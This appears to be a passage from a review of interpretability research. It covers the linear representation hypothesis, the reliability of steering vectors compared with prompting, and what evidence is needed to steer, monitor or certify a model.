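Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. (This is a different Lee from the lead author of the survey on linear representations.) Their example is a translation model that makes "doctor" masculine in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. More data of the same kind won't help, so researchers need sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. The main extra work in meeting this standard is collecting data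 that separate the possibilities.

They also rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

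These ratings are hard to check because the main text gives no scoring rules. They also conflict with those of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who rate sparse autoencoders as falsifiable. Both ratings may be reasonable, since a sparse autoencoder can produce a vague label or a precise prediction. To meet the standard, authors have to show that their particular claim could have failed, even if they use an approved method.

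### What researchers use the linear representation hypothesis for

In Lee and colleagues' survey, most of the papers that use the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) do not test it. The survey sorts 67 papers by the role the hypothesis plays in them, and 38 use it as a working assumption to justify methods such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Only six papers appear as sources of counterexamples. Some papers fill more than one role, and one of these both reports linear features and assumes them.

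A counterexample affects these 67 papers in different ways. Five derive theoretical results from the hypothesis. If a proof assumes that a model represents a feature linearly, and the model does not, the proof does not establish its result for that feature in that model.

A counterexample to a broad claim doesn't undo earlier observations. Researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. A counterexample found in a recurrent network doesn't change that result, but it weakens the argument that a linear method was the right one to use. A researcher who tried only linear methods can't rule out that a non-linear one would have found more.

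Lee and colleagues also warn against justifying a method with evidence from unrelated cases. For example, a paper about sentiment in a model's middle layers may cite "the LRH" to justify its method, even though the cited evidence consists of theorems about the last layer and experiments on other features. Testing the feature and layer in question directly gives better evidence and often takes little work.

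### When steering vectors fail

Steering vectors show how much a method's success can vary under one general assumption. Researchers often make such a vector from pairs of examples. To steer a model towards immediate rewards, for instance, they pair an answer that takes $10 now with one that waits a week for $100. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations for the two answers, the steering vector is

s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻) over all pairs

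*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigates why steering is unreliable, using 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering worked better for behaviours whose pairs gave similar differences. This makes geometric sense because the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from both, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel completely.

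Steering also worked better when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. The thesis measures this separation as the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. Averages 4 units apart with a spread of 4 score 1, while averages 2 units apart with a spread of 0.5 score 4. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no correlation between steering success and the distance between the averages, which may be because distance alone ignores the spread. This may not fully explain the disagreement, since the more steerable behaviours in the thesis also tended to have larger distances.

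The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. That is a plausible explanation, but a failed steering attempt is weak evidence against the LRH, because steering can fail for other reasons:

- **The strength may be wrong.** *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.
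- **Concepts may overlap.** *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) keeps the assumption that concepts are linear but drops the assumption that their directions are at right angles. It derives unstable steering from the resulting geometry, which differs from one input to the next.
- **The layer may be wrong.** Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B did nothing for five kinds of factual question, although it worked at later layers.

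Billa's test can predict many of these failures before anyone tries to steer. It applies the model's own final output step to the activations at an earlier layer and counts how often this already gives the right answer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering, depending on the model. Concepts related to continents scored 0.70 in one case, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering had little effect on them.

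Billa also reports when this pattern disappears. The correlation was only 0.18, and could easily have arisen by chance, among the five original kinds of question, which differed in format and number of possible answers. The strong result came from concepts that Billa had matched on both, and it covers only single-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word) in models with up to about eight billion weights.

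In many cases, a small non-linear network could extract the answer from layers where the output step could not. These cases show that the information is not yet in the form the model uses for output. Billa calls the information non-linearly encoded, but the cases don't establish this. The output step is only one linear map, as Billa acknowledges elsewhere, and a different one might have worked. The cases are therefore compatible with the LRH.

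### Is steering better than asking?

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour also needs to know whether steering is better than the alternatives. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma 2 models. It measured how strongly each method made a model express a chosen concept, and how much the method harmed fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. No activation steering method made a model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without doing more harm overall. On the larger model, one steering method raised the expression score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but it measurably harmed these other qualities.

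The harm generally grew with the strength of the effect. When Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to other languages, the target effect often persisted, but the side effects tended to get worse. Steering still has the advantage that users can adjust its strength continuously. These results count against relying on steering where a prompt would work, whether or not the LRH is true.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a sound way to test a steering vector for practical use. Researchers set a limit on how much capability the model may lose, choose the layer and strength that give the largest effect within that limit, and then test them on new examples. They may not change either setting afterwards, so the final test is of a claim fixed in advance.

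### Match the evidence to the use

The evidence a method needs depends on what would go wrong if it failed. The uses below are ordered from the least demanding claim to the most demanding.

| Use | Claim it relies on | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steer one behaviour in one model | This vector works on prompts like these | New prompts, side effects and a comparison with prompting |
| Monitor a known feature with a probe | The probe stays accurate on the inputs the model will meet | Error rates on unfamiliar inputs |
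| Describe most of what a model represents | Most of its features are linear | A fair sample of features |
| Certify that a model lacks some mechanism | The search would find the mechanism in whatever form it took | Tests on models with deliberately hidden mechanisms of several forms |

An onion representation in a small recurrent network has almost no bearing on the first use, because a steering vector that works on new prompts works even if most other features are non-linear. However, it may not work on the same model retrained from a different random initialization. McCann applied three steering vectors unchanged to small language models trained from other random initializations, and the vectors disturbed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the model they came from.

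Certification is different because it relies on a search finding nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain harmful mechanism. The search finds the mechanism 95% of the time if it is linear, never finds it if it is nonlinear, and raises no false alarms. The table shows, for invented inputs, the chance that the mechanism is present after the search finds nothing.

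| Share of such mechanisms that are non-linear | Remaining chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

Even if only one such mechanism in twenty is non-linear, the remaining risk nearly doubles, so a generic claim that most features are linear is not enough for certification. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and check them for safety, which would require something close to the strict claim.

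The strict claim would not be enough either, because the search could still miss a linear feature. Lee, Liu and colleagues cite a case where a feature for refusing requests, found in chat text, did not carry over to web text in the same model. A model may also have an ability that no single feature represents. For example, a chess program can choose the better of two moves by searching through thousands of positions, without storing "this move is better" anywhere before the search ends.

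### Keep the hypothesis, widen the toolbox or presume it false?

Researchers have drawn different lessons from the counterexamples to the LRH. Olah argues that imperfect theories can remain productive. This has been true for exploration, since people looking for directions have found many that change a model's behaviour predictably. That success is a good reason to keep looking for directions, but we can't infer from it what the search has missed.

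Some researchers go further than the counterexamples require and presume that strong forms of the hypothesis are false until someone shows otherwise. They reason that people train neural networks to learn functions nobody could write down, so it would be surprising if everything important in them took one simple form. Many of them still accept that some features are linear. Their presumption is the right starting point for certification, where wrongly assuming linearity could hide what one is looking for. It matters much less to someone steering a single behaviour, who can test the steering vector directly.

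Csordás and colleagues conclude that interpretability researchers should not limit themselves to linear methods. Their results are good evidence for this, since linear probes alone would have suggested that the small networks had not stored most of the sequence. But using a wider range of methods requires stricter controls. Anyone who adds a flexible non-linear method should also run it on a network with random weights, where it ought to find nothing.
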